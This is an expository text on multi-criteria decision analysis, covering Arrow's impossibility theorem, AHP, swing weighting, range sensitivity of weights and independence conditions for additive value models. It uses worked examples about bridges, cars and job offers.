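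Suppose timber scores 80 on cost and 30 on appearance, while stone scores 40 and 60. Timber has the higher total, 110 against 100. But the unit on each interval scale is arbitrary, so the council may double every appearance score. Stone then has the higher total, 160 against 140.

If each criterion has its own interval scale, the overall ranking must stay the same when we replace each score v with av + b, where a is positive and both a and b can differ between criteria. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1976) call this kind of requirement an invariance axiom. Such a change can turn two options' scores on a criterion into any other two scores in the same order. For example, (v − 30)/30 turns appearance scores of 30 and 60 into 0 and 1, and multiplying by 1,000 then gives 0 and 1,000. So when a rule that meets Arrow's conditions compares two options, it can use only which one is better on each criterion,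 whether or not the rule adds scores.

A third option would show whether the gap between two options' scores on a criterion was large or small compared with another gap on that criterion. But independence requires the rule to compare two options using only their own scores. The rule can therefore use only their order on each criterion, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

Arrow's impossibility result no longer applies if the units are comparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, scores can then be multiplied by a number a and shifted by a number b, where a must be the same for every scale but b can differ. This multiplies the difference between two options' totals by a, so the option with the higher total stays ahead. *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations* (Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno, 2021) reports that Ralph Keeney proved in 1976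 that averaging ratings meets all of Arrow's conditions, and adds that this requires every judge to use the same scale. For criteria, the council would have to choose weights that set how many points on appearance make up for one point on cost.

### The claim for the Analytic Hierarchy Process

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the decision maker compares options two at a time and says how many times as good one is as the other. *Examples of Difficulties with Ordinal Preference That Disappear with Cardinal Preference* (Saaty and Vargas, 1996) argues that replacing ordinal comparisons with cardinal ones makes Arrow's theorem "no longer an impossibility". This claim seems to contradict Sen.

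Their rule multiplies the ratios. If timber is twice as good as stone on cost and two thirds as good on appearance, the product is 4/3. That is more than 1, so timber is ahead. Saaty and Vargas state the rule for several people, but it works in the same way for several criteria. If the judgements are consistent, multiplying the ratios amounts to ranking the options by the product of their scores:

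(4 × 2) / (2 × 3) = 8/6 = 4/3

Here timber scores 4 and 2, and stone scores 2 and 3, so their products are 8 and 6. Ranking by products is complete and transitive, compares any two options using only their own scores, respects weak Pareto and has no dictator. Changing the unit on either criterion leaves the ranking the same, since multiplying both cost scores by 10 multiplies both products by 10. The rule therefore escapes the impossibility as long as every score is positive.

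But Sen's result is about interval scales, which also allow a change of zero. Adding 10 to both cost scores makes timber's product 14 × 2 = 28 and stone's 12 × 3 = 36, so stone is now ahead. The rule therefore works only if every criterion has a ratio scale. Saaty and Vargas's claim is right for ratio judgements, but not if "cardinal" includes interval scales.

Saaty and Vargas also don't use this rule in their own example with several criteria. In the example, a group of researchers has written some software and is choosing between four courses of action, such as a joint venture or independent funding, based on four objectives, such as profit and market share. On each objective, the scores of the four options add up to 1. Saaty and Vargas multiply each score by the weight of its objective and add up the results for each option, which gives 0.389 for independent funding and 0.335 for the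 joint venture.

Dividing each score by the total for its criterion makes the result depend on which options are included. The table shows this calculation with equal weights, first for the timber and stone scores above and then with a third bridge that scores 9 on cost and 1 on appearance.

| Bridge | Two bridges | Three bridges |
|---|---|---|
| Timber | 4/6 + 2/5 ≈ 1.07 | 4/15 + 2/6 = 0.60 |
| Stone | 2/6 + 3/5 ≈ 0.93 | 2/15 + 3/6 ≈ 0.63 |
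| Third bridge | – | 9/15 + 1/6 ≈ 0.77 |

Adding the third bridge reverses the order of timber and stone even though no judgement about them changes, so this version of AHP violates independence, as the Borda count does.

### Does the theorem apply to engineering design?

Engineers have argued over Arrow's theorem since the 1990s, because many of their methods combine grades on several criteria. Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, conclude that the theorem has "only indirect application" to their field. Their main reason is that engineers explicitly compare degrees of preference across criteria, whereas Arrow didn't allow such comparisons between voters.

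Maarten Franssen disagreed in 2005. According to Gaertner's *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (2018), Franssen thinks that choosing by several criteria has the same structure as choosing by several people's preferences. Arrow's theorem would then apply to a single engineer with several criteria as well as to a team whose members disagree.

Scott and Antonsson also argue that engineering criteria don't produce every possible combination of rankings. They write that nearly all requirements take one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. In each case, options get steadily worse as they move away from the best level. Such rankings are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparisons never form a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their rankings are single-peaked.

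But Black's result requires that the options can be arranged along one line that works for every voter, or here for every criterion. Gaertner gives an example with four car designs in which each criterion is simple but no such line exists.

| Design | Weight in kg (less is better) | Power per tonne in bhp (more is better) | Cost (less is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 300 | 6,300 |
| b | 1,050 | 314 | 6,600 |
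| c | 1,100 | 318 | 7,000 |
| d | 1,300 | 308 | 6,200 |

Design a beats b on weight and cost, b beats d on weight and power, and d beats a on power and cost. If rankings are single-peaked along some ordering of three options, the middle option never ranks last. But a, b and d each rank last on one criterion, so none of them can be in the middle.

Single-peaked rankings are more common in some subjects than in others. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of language models and measures, and the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects for 1,426 (41%) of them. An engineer can't assume that rankings are single-peaked, but can check before using majority comparisons.

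The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to unrestricted domain for a different reason. Voters can change their minds, but a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. The cheaper of two bridges is cheaper whatever anyone thinks, so in her view a rule shouldn't have to handle the opposite ranking. One answer is that the council may have to choose its rule before it has the estimates. Another is that some versions of the theorem apply to a single set of rankings. They replace independence with neutrality, which requires a rule to treat two pairs of options alike if they show the same pattern across the criteria. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that neutrality excludes other relevant information. For bridges, this could include how much they differ in cost, but a council that has only rankings doesn't know that.

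Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about choosing between theories by criteria such as accuracy and simplicity. Samir Okasha, whose work Gaertner discusses, points out that Bayesians multiply a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. This method escapes Arrow's theorem because probabilities are on an absolute scale. Jacob Stegenga replies that scientists usually have only ordinal measures of virtues like simplicity, and can't compare these measures with one another.

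Both sides of the engineering debate can be right about different projects. If a designer can say how much extra strength would justify an extra $1,000, degrees of preference are comparable across criteria and Scott and Antonsson's main argument holds. If the designer has only rankings, or a separate scale for each criterion, Franssen is right that the theorem applies. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) makes a similar point about decisions that affect several people, where the possible rules depend on both the conditions imposed and the comparisons available between those people.

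### Improving the worst criterion first

A council may be able to compare levels across criteria but not differences between levels. It might agree that a "poor" grade for cost is as bad as a "poor" grade for appearance, but not know whether going from poor to fair is a bigger improvement than going from fair to good. The grades are still ordinal, but any relabelling must preserve their order and be the same for every criterion.

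This is enough for a rule that compares options by their worst grades. In the example at the start, A has grades of 3 and 1 and B has two 2s, so B wins. Giving grades 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 2 and 5 or the values 1, 4 and 5 changed which option had the higher total, but B's worst grade is higher than A's in both cases.

Suppose the council grades each bridge from 1 to 5 on every criterion. If two bridges tie on their worst grades, the council can compare their second-worst grades, and so on.

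| Bridge | Cost | Load | Appearance | Grades from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Steel | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2, 3, 5 |
| Stone | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1, 4, 5 |
| Repaired | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1, 3, 4 |

Timber and steel have the same worst grade, and it is better than the worst grade of either stone or the repaired bridge. Timber's second-worst grade is higher than steel's, so timber ranks first. Stone comes third and the repaired bridge last. The grades give the same order on each criterion as the council's original rankings, but they also let the council compare across criteria. For example, timber's grade for load is worse than its grade for appearance.

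This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It compares two options using only their own grades, never produces a cycle and has no dictator. Gaertner notes that comparable levels also let us apply John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a society by the position of its worst-off members.

Comparable levels also allow other rules, such as comparing the best grades first, so the council still has to decide that the worst grade matters most. It could also use the median, which is the middle grade when the grades are in order. Timber and stone would then tie at 4, ahead of steel and the repaired bridge at 3. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have developed a voting method based on median grades that makes more use of the other grades.

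All these rules depend on a grade meaning the same thing on every criterion. If the council graded the second criterion so strictly that a 1 there was better than a 2 on the first, B's worst result would be its 2 on the first criterion. A's 3 and 1 would both be better than that, so A would win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when people may grade by very different standards, grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies again.

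Written definitions of scores don't guarantee that judges apply a common standard. Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno describe a competition in which 63 judges scored 58 student papers, with each judge reading three to five. The organisers had defined every score by comparison with published research. One paper still got 9 for its contribution to the field from one judge and 4.5 from another, although both ranked it first among the papers they read. The judges may have disagreed about the paper, or one may have been stricter, but we can't tell which from the scores.

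Even with a common standard, comparing options by their worst grades first ignores how much an option gains on other criteria. A bridge graded 2, 2 and 2 ranks above one graded 1, 5 and 5. The second bridge might be far better if the step from 1 to 2 is tiny, but to find out, the council would have to compare the sizes of improvements on different criteria.

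## When may scores on several criteria be weighted and added?

A council that wants to set an improvement on one criterion against an improvement on another can use the additive model. It scores each option on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ is the option's level on the first criterion, such as its cost, v₁(x₁) is the score for that level, and w₁ is the weight. Analysts usually score the worst level on each criterion 0 and the best 100, and choose weights that add up to 1, so every total lies between 0 and 100. Smith and Dyer call this the standard model in applied work. A study for the US Air Force used it to compare 43 concepts for air and space systems on 134 criteria.

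### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose we change the unit and zero of the first criterion's score, so that v₁′ = av₁ + b. Then v₁ = (v₁′ − b)/a, and

w₁v₁ = (w₁/a)v₁′ − w₁b/a

The last term is the same for every option, so it can't affect the ranking. The ranking stays the same if we divide the weight by *a*, but it may change if we leave the weight alone. Earlier, doubling the appearance scores turned timber's lead of 110 to 100 into a lead of 160 to 140 for stone. If the council also halves the weight on appearance, from 1 to 1/2, timber is ahead again by 110 to 100.

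The ratio of two criteria's weights is the rate at which points on one exchange for points on the other, and one pair of equally good changes, one on each criterion, is enough to fix it. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, describe someone choosing a flat who values a $20 cut in rent as much as living 10 miles closer to work. If the rent cut adds 10 points on the rent scale and the shorter journey adds 50 on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance. If the same 10 miles covered the whole distance scale and added 100 points, rent would need ten times the weight, even though the person's preferences were the same.

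A criterion's weight should depend on how much the options differ on it, as well as on how important it is. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), illustrates this with a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but if all the cars are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose.

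### Swing weights

The guidance recommends swing weighting, in which people compare the improvements from worst to best on each criterion. Suppose the council has ruled out the repaired bridge and has these details of the other three options, with scores in brackets.

| Bridge | Cost | Load capacity | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | $400,000 (100) | 10 tonnes (0) | (60) |
| Steel | $600,000 (50) | 30 tonnes (100) | (0) |
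| Stone | $800,000 (0) | 25 tonnes (75) | (100) |

The cost scores assume that each dollar saved is as big an improvement as any other dollar saved, and the load scores assume the same for each extra tonne. The councillors rated appearance directly.

1. The analyst describes an imaginary bridge with the worst level on every criterion. It costs $800,000, carries 10 tonnes and looks like the steel one.
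2. The councillors may raise one criterion to its best level. They choose to cut the cost to $400,000, so that swing gets 100.
3. They judge that going from 10 to 30 tonnes is 60% as big an improvement, and that going from the steel bridge's appearance to the stone bridge's is 40% as big. Those swings get 60 and 40.
4. Dividing by the sum of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for load and 0.2 for appearance.

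Timber then gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 = 62 points, steel gets 55 and stone gets 42.5. Under these weights, an extra 20 tonnes of load capacity is worth 60% of a $400,000 saving, which is $240,000, or $12,000 a tonne.

Suppose the builder cuts the price of the stone bridge to $600,000. This halves the range of costs. On the new scale, timber still scores 100, but steel and stone both score 0. The swing in cost is now half as big an improvement, so it gets 50 instead of 100. The three swings now add up to 150, so the weights become 1/3 for cost, 0.4 for load and about 0.27 for appearance.

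| Bridge | Before the price cut | After, with old weights | After, with new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | 62 | 62 | 49.3 |
| Steel | 55 | 30 | 40 |
| Stone | 42.5 | 42.5 | 56.7 |

Stone wins with the new weights, but timber wins with the old ones. Under the old weights, stone's total stays the same even though stone has become $200,000 cheaper. Keeping them also halves the implied price of load capacity to $6,000 a tonne, although no councillor has changed their mind about its value.

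Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's general rule is to multiply each old weight by the share of the old scale, in points, that the new range covers, then divide all the weights by their new sum. The weight on cost becomes 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 after the first step and 0.25/(0.25 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1/3 after the second. If the councillors thought that the first $200,000 saved mattered more than the second, the range from $400,000 to $600,000 would cover less than half of the old points, and the weight on cost would have to fall below 1/3.

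### Weights that change too little

The councillors don't have to get the new weight for cost exactly right. Stone wins as long as they lower the swing weight for cost from 100 to less than 61. But that reduction is more than three quarters of the full adjustment, and most people in experiments adjust by less.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight six criteria for choosing a flat and six for siting a gas plant, then changed the range of one criterion in each problem and asked again. They told the students to take ranges into account. Of the 40 revised weights from 20 students, 19 moved in the right direction, and only one was correct. The correct changes were fairly small, so the researchers tried a simpler problem with other students. In it, an experimenter considered petrol mileage twice as important as a car's weight, given cars that did 10 to 30 miles per gallon. The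 researchers asked what should happen to this ratio if every car's mileage doubled. That would double the range of mileage, so the ratio should rise from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students, 24 replied that nothing should change, and five gave the right answer.

Later studies found more adjustment, but still less than the theory requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested two methods of finding weights, and people adjusted too little with both. They measured the adjustment with an index that is 0 if the weights stay the same and 1 if they change by the right amount. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, reports that the index averaged 0.34 in their study.

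Weights depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods. Weights from direct ratings of importance did not respond to the range, while swing weights and weights from trade-offs responded, but not enough. Monat gives Fischer's index values as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-offs. Trade-offs are not a perfect standard either, since they gave the most important criterion more weight than the other two methods did.

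People may adjust weights too little for the range of the options because they already have a range in mind when they judge importance. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggested this after noticing that people can usually rank criteria by importance before seeing any options. An experiment by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron fits this explanation. Monat reports that weights did not depend on the range in five of their six experiments, and that the exception used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, for which people had no ranges of their own.

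Ranges also affect what people buy. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products in a laboratory. Price increases that widened the range led to more purchases, and adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more. Under-adjusted weights would have a similar effect, because spreading the same number of points over a wider range of prices makes each dollar count for less. But the experiment was about purchases, and people may buy more for other reasons when the range is wide.

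Wrong weights often lead to the same choice as correct ones. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the best option under the students' weights differed from the best option under the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases. The risk of a wrong choice is greatest when a heavily weighted criterion has a narrow range.

### Local and global scales

A local scale runs from the worst to the best option on the list, so its ends move when the list changes. A global scale's ends don't depend on the list. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) describes both and warns against making a global scale too narrow, which might exclude useful options.

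Monat proposes asking people for importance weights, which they are reluctant to change anyway, and using these weights with global scales. In one of Monat's examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and three other criteria 0.1 each, but the three cars cost almost the same. The global scales run from $20,000 to $12,000 for price, from 12 to 35 miles per gallon for mileage, and from 0 to 10 for performance and style. The last two rows of the table show the totals out of 10.

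| Criterion | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total with local scales | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Total with global scales | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

On the local scales, saving $200 is worth all ten points for price, and the Cavalier has the highest total by a wide margin despite being no better than either rival on any other criterion. The Accord has the highest total on the global scales, where the same $200 is worth a quarter of a point.

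Local scales would give the same answer with the right weights. The prices cover $200 of an $8,000 range, or 1/40, so the local weight for price should be 0.7/40 = 0.0175. Adjusting the other three weights in the same way reproduces every gap between the global totals exactly. The choice between local and global scales therefore depends on which scale's questions people answer better.

Monat tested this with 42 people and a similar list of cars priced at around $23,000. With importance weights and global scales, all 42 put the Accord first and the Saturn ahead of the Cavalier. With swing weights and local scales, one person didn't put the Accord first, and six put the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn. Global scales also did better for televisions, but the difference wasn't significant for electric guitars, where few people gave price much weight. Most participants found importance weights easier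 than swing weights.

These results are weaker evidence for global scales than they seem. Monat deliberately chose lists on which local scales were likely to go wrong, and counted an answer as correct if it matched what a sensible buyer was expected to prefer. Ranking the Cavalier above the Saturn isn't obviously a mistake, because the Saturn cost $100 more and was better only by one mile per gallon and one point for style.

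Global scales also leave people free to choose the ends of the scale. In the car experiment, the worst price people could imagine ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If the buyer in the example moved the worst price from $20,000 to $60,000 and kept the weight of 0.7, each dollar would count for a sixth as much. Importance weights can be trusted only if people had the same range in mind when they gave the weight and when they named the ends. Monat suspects that they do, but says this still needs testing.

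An analyst can avoid relying on that by asking for swing weights over the global range. This takes the range into account only once, not twice as Monat worries, provided that the swings run between the same two ends as the scores. The council could, for example, fix its cost scale at $300,000 to $1 million before seeing any bids, compare that whole swing with the others, and keep the same weights when a builder changes a price.

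### Mutual preferential independence

Even with perfect weights, a sum can represent the decision maker's preferences only if the trade-offs between some criteria don't depend on the levels of the others. To check this, the analyst can ask the council, which would pay $12,000 for an extra tonne of capacity on a handsome bridge, whether it would pay the same on an ugly one.

A group of criteria is preferentially independent of the others if the ranking of options that differ only on criteria in the group stays the same whatever the fixed levels of the other criteria. Criteria are mutually preferentially independent if this is true of every group. With three criteria, it is enough to check each pair against the third.

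If two bridges look the same, their totals contain the same term for appearance, which cancels when we compare them. The comparison then depends only on cost and load, whatever the bridges look like. Adding the scores therefore requires that the decision maker's preference between two such bridges not depend on their shared appearance.

The council's preferences could fail the test if the council also cared about width. It might pay a lot for extra load capacity on a bridge wide enough for an ambulance but nothing for it on a footbridge. No single set of weights on cost, load and width would then be right for both bridges.

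When at least three criteria matter and they vary continuously, mutual preferential independence is also sufficient. Smith and Dyer explain that an additive score then ranks the options correctly, and that any two such scores differ only by a change of the form av + b. With two criteria, this independence requires only that a better level on one criterion is better whatever the level of the other. That does not guarantee an additive score, so a further condition on trade-offs is needed.

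Preferential independence concerns what people want, not whether criteria influence each other in the world. The British guidance asks for criteria without causal links, but causally linked criteria can still be preferentially independent. For example, a stronger bridge may cost more because it is stronger, yet the council can still be willing to pay the same amount per tonne of load capacity whatever the bridge looks like. Conversely, width and load capacity might be unrelated among the bridges on offer, yet the value of one could depend on the other.

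### Difference independence

Mutual preferential independence guarantees that an additive score exists, but the analyst still has to find it. The analyst usually scores one criterion at a time by asking about improvements, for example whether going from 10 to 20 tonnes is as big an improvement as going from 20 to 30. This requires a further condition, difference independence. A criterion is difference independent of the others if an improvement on it is equally big whatever levels the others are fixed at.

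Here the analyst could ask whether raising capacity from 10 to 30 tonnes is just as big an improvement on an ugly bridge as on a handsome one. If lifespan is also a criterion, the analyst could ask the same question about a bridge that lasts 20 years and one that lasts 100. The answer is less likely to be yes in this case, because the extra capacity may well seem a bigger improvement on the bridge that lasts longer.

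In 1979, Dyer and Sarin gave conditions for an additive score whose differences also measure strength of preference. In Smith and Dyer's summary, the criteria must be mutually preferentially independent, the decision maker's comparisons must be difference consistent, and at least one criterion must be difference independent of the others.

One criterion is enough for the following reason. Let A be an additive score for the person's ranking, and let V be a score that also represents strength of preference. Both give the same ranking, so V = f(A) for some increasing function f. Suppose that an improvement in load adds d points to A. If load is difference independent, the increase in V,

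f(A + d) − f(A)

can't depend on how many points the other criteria contribute to A. Equal steps in A therefore always add equal amounts to V. When load varies continuously, this holds for small steps of every size, so f must be a straight line and V is additive as well.

Analysts often overlook difference independence. Smith and Dyer found several published studies that scored each criterion separately but justified adding the scores by mutual preferential independence alone. In the Air Force study, teams first agreed on the shape of each criterion's curve, such as a straight line or an S. Without difference independence, these shapes may not show how large the improvements are.

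The two methods are easy to confuse, as in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025). The paper lists both independence conditions and defines a midpoint by trade-offs with another criterion. But in its procedure, the analyst asks whether the two halves of the range are equally desirable changes, with the other criteria fixed. The answers match the definition only if difference independence holds. In an experiment with 320 people, Sun and colleagues also found that the analyst's first suggestion for the midpoint could shift the whole curve and therefore the options' totals. Asking people to name a midpoint without a suggestion reduced the effect.

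According to the British guidance, total scores indicate "how much better" one option is than another. They do so only if difference independence holds. If only mutual preferential independence holds, the totals rank the options, but the gaps between them don't measure improvements.

### Quality and length of life

Smith and Dyer's health example, which came up earlier with consumption held fixed, shows what can go wrong when trade-offs are independent but improvements are not. With consumption included, the formula for the person's strength of preference is

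v(q, l, c) = q × √l × u(c)

where q is quality of life, l is the number of years and u(c) is a positive function that increases with yearly consumption c. When the person compares two lives with the same consumption, u(c) multiplies both values and cancels. The same happens with either of the other criteria, so the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. But they are not difference independent. If u(c) = 1, raising quality from 0.5 to 1 adds 1 to the value of a 4-year life and 3 to the value of a 36-year life.

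As before, taking logarithms gives a sum that ranks the options in the same order:

ln q + ½ ln l + ln u(c)

This explains the two midpoints found earlier for quality between 0.2 and 1. The trade-off midpoint, 0.447, is halfway on the logarithmic scale, while the answer to a direct question about improvements, 0.60, is halfway on the scale of q itself. The trade-off midpoint doesn't depend on how many years the person starts with. For either half of the range, someone with 50 years would give up 40 and someone with 45 would give up 36, which is 80% in both cases.

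An analyst who asks only direct questions about improvements will find that the score for quality is a straight line in q, that the score for years follows √l and that the score for consumption follows u(c). Each answer is true. The mistake is to add them, as

λ₁q + λ₂√l + λ₃u(c)

where the λs are weights, because no increasing function turns the original product into this sum.

An example with fixed consumption and lifetimes from 2 to 50 years shows the effect on a decision. If a person starts with 2 years at quality 0.2, raising quality to 1 gives a value of 1 × √2, and raising the lifetime to 50 years gives 0.2 × √50, which is also √2. Both improvements add the same value, so quality and lifetime each get a weight of 0.5. The table compares two lives using both kinds of score, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

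| Life | Value, q × √l | Total of separately judged scores | Total of logarithmic scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 years at quality 0.6 | 2.55 | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| 4.5 years at quality 1 | 2.12 | 56.3 | 62.6 |

The person prefers the longer life, but the weighted sum of the separately judged scores is higher for the shorter one. This happens even though the person answered every question correctly and the swing weights are right for the starting point. Each swing was judged with the other criterion at its worst level, where extra quality adds little because there are few years to enjoy it, and extra years add little because their quality is low. The sum therefore leaves out the additional value of having both more years and better quality.

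The logarithmic scores rank these two lives and any others correctly, but they misstate the size of improvements. At 25 years, raising quality from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 1 to the person's value, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 2. Both changes double quality, so each adds 21.5 points to the logarithmic total. Doubling quality adds the same number of points whether the person has 4 years left or 36. The logarithmic scores can therefore be used to choose among this person's options, but not to compare improvements.

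Smith and Dyer mention two remedies. The analyst can redefine the criteria so that difference independence holds, perhaps by treating quality and length of life as a single criterion. Or the analyst can check a weaker condition, under which the other criteria may change the sizes of improvements but not their order. The example meets this condition, since raising quality of life from 0.4 to 0.8 is a bigger improvement than raising it from 0.2 to 0.4, however many years the person has. If mutual preferential independence also holds, the overall score either adds or multiplies the separate scores. *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions* (1997) points out that Dyer and Sarin's theorem for this result needs an extra technical condition.

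### Willingness to pay

Smith and Dyer wrote their paper as an argument between themselves, and Smith's side is that money can replace judgements about improvements. Return to the doctor with the five job offers, who now also cares about salary and prestige. Suppose she thinks that $100,000 in Los Angeles is exactly as good as $120,000 in Ann Arbor, if the prestige is the same. Los Angeles is then worth $20,000 to her. If higher prestige is worth $15,000, she can compare two offers by converting everything to salary:

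- Los Angeles with a $100,000 salary and lower prestige is worth 100,000 + 20,000 = $120,000.
- Ann Arbor with a $110,000 salary and higher prestige is worth 110,000 + 15,000 = $125,000.

She should take the job in Ann Arbor. Each part of the additive total comes from a choice between jobs, so nobody had to ask her which improvement is bigger.

This calculation requires mutual preferential independence, because otherwise the $20,000 for Los Angeles could depend on prestige. It also assumes that the $20,000 doesn't depend on her salary. Dyer replies that this second assumption reintroduces difference independence, because it makes a move to Los Angeles worth the same amount at every salary. Using those dollars to measure improvements also makes value linear in money, so a raise from $50,000 to $60,000 counts as the same size of improvement as one from $350,000 to $360,000.

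Suppose instead that the doctor values salary, in thousands of dollars, by its square root. Los Angeles is then worth √120 − √100, or about 0.95 points. The table shows how much extra salary she would need in Ann Arbor to make up for it.

| Salary in Los Angeles | Equally good salary in Ann Arbor | Worth of Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $64,400 | $14,400 |
| $100,000 | $120,000 | $20,000 |
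| $400,000 | $439,100 | $39,100 |

Her preferences can still be additive and difference independent, with Los Angeles adding 0.95 points at any salary, but no single dollar amount is worth those 0.95 points at every salary. The willingness-to-pay method is therefore more restrictive than scoring improvements directly, though using a single amount causes little error if the salaries on offer are close together.

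Some decisions also lack a suitable money criterion. Smith and Dyer point out that in the public sector, the experts who can judge a criterion may have little connection to the organisation that pays. An engineer may be able to tell the council how much better 30 tonnes is than 10, but not know what the council would give up for that improvement.

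## What changes when performance is judged by targets met?

A target is a level of performance that an outcome either reaches or misses. Suppose a council needs its new bridge to carry the local fire engine, which weighs 18 tonnes. Raising the bridge's capacity from 10 tonnes to 17 gains the council nothing, but raising it from 17 to 18 meets the target. To judge a bridge, the council only has to know whether its capacity is at least 18 tonnes. An ordinal scale is enough for this, because the same bridges would pass if the council relabelled all the capacities, including the target, in any way that kept their order.

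### A known target

Score an outcome 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it misses. Any strictly increasing relabelling replaces the 0 with some number c and the 1 with a larger number d, which is the change

v' = (d − c)v + c

A score v with only two levels, target met or target missed, is always on an interval scale, even if we know only which level is better, because any rescaling that preserves their order can be written as av + b with a > 0. All improvements that cross the target raise the score by the same amount, and other improvements leave it unchanged.

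If an outcome scores 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, averages of the scores are meaningful, and the average score of an uncertain outcome is its probability of reaching the target. A decision maker who can't be sure of reaching the target can choose the option most likely to reach it. The economist Charles Manski studied this rule in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1986) and showed that its predictions stay the same under any change to the utilities that preserves their order.

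Suppose a council is choosing between two bridge designs, and an inspector will grade the finished bridge from 1 to 5. The first design is equally likely to get a 2 or a 5, and the second is certain to get a 3. The first has the higher average grade, 3.5 against 3, but if we relabel grade 3 as 3.9, the second does. If the council instead compares the designs by their probability of meeting a target grade, relabeling the grades doesn't change the comparison. The second design is certain to meet a target of grade 3, and the first has a probability of 0.5. If the target is grade 4, the first still has a probability of 0.5, and the second cannot meet it. The council no longer has to decide how far apart the grades are, but its choice now depends on where it sets the target.

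Manski also studied a rule that fixes the probability and compares outcome levels. For example, a decision maker could choose the option with the highest median outcome. Because this rule also needs only a ranking of outcomes, Manski and Mullahy consider it in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Health Policy?* as a way to evaluate health policies without cardinal utilities.

### An uncertain target

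Suppose the county is about to replace the fire engine. The council thinks the new one will weigh 12 tonnes with probability 0.5, 18 tonnes with probability 0.3 and 26 tonnes with probability 0.2. If T is the new engine's weight, the score of a bridge with capacity x is P(x ≥ T), the probability that the bridge can carry the engine.

| Capacity in tonnes | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
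| Probability of carrying the engine | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Each step adds 5 tonnes of capacity, but the steps raise the probability of meeting the target by 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0.2. The size of an improvement is the probability that the target lies above the old level and no higher than the new one. These probabilities give the council a cardinal score without anyone comparing improvements, because they contain information that the order of the capacities lacks.

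The bridge's capacity may be uncertain as well. If it will be 15 or 30 tonnes with equal probability, depending on the ground, the bridge can carry the new engine with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A bridge that is certain to hold 20 tonnes is slightly better, at 0.8. In general, for an uncertain outcome X,

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(x ≥ T)

where the sum runs over all possible levels x. This is the formula for expected utility, with P(x ≥ T) as the utility of x. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, show that the translation also works in reverse. We can rescale a bounded utility function to run from 0 to 1 and then read it as the probability distribution of a target. From choices that satisfy Savage's axioms for expected utility, nobody can tell whether a person is maximising expected utility or the probability of reaching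 an uncertain target.

The doctor's answers about gambles gave Boston a utility of 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. We can also call this a 70% chance that Boston is good enough for her, even if she has no standard in mind that Boston could meet or miss. Bordley and LiCalzi's proof constructs the target from the utility function, so it doesn't show that the target exists outside the mathematics. The council can ask the county which fire engines it is considering, but the doctor's 70% may be just another name for her answer about gambles. If so, a gain in probability is just a difference in utility, which need not measure her strength of preference.

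Bordley and LiCalzi also use targets to explain attitudes to risk. If low targets are the most likely, early improvements add more to the probability of meeting the target than later ones do, which makes a person risk averse. If the most likely target is the present level, that probability rises fastest around the present level. The person then avoids risks with gains and seeks them with losses, as in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. People are usually less sure of their future targets than of their present ones, which spreads the probability over a wider range of targets. In one of Bordley and LiCalzi's examples, this weakens both tendencies.

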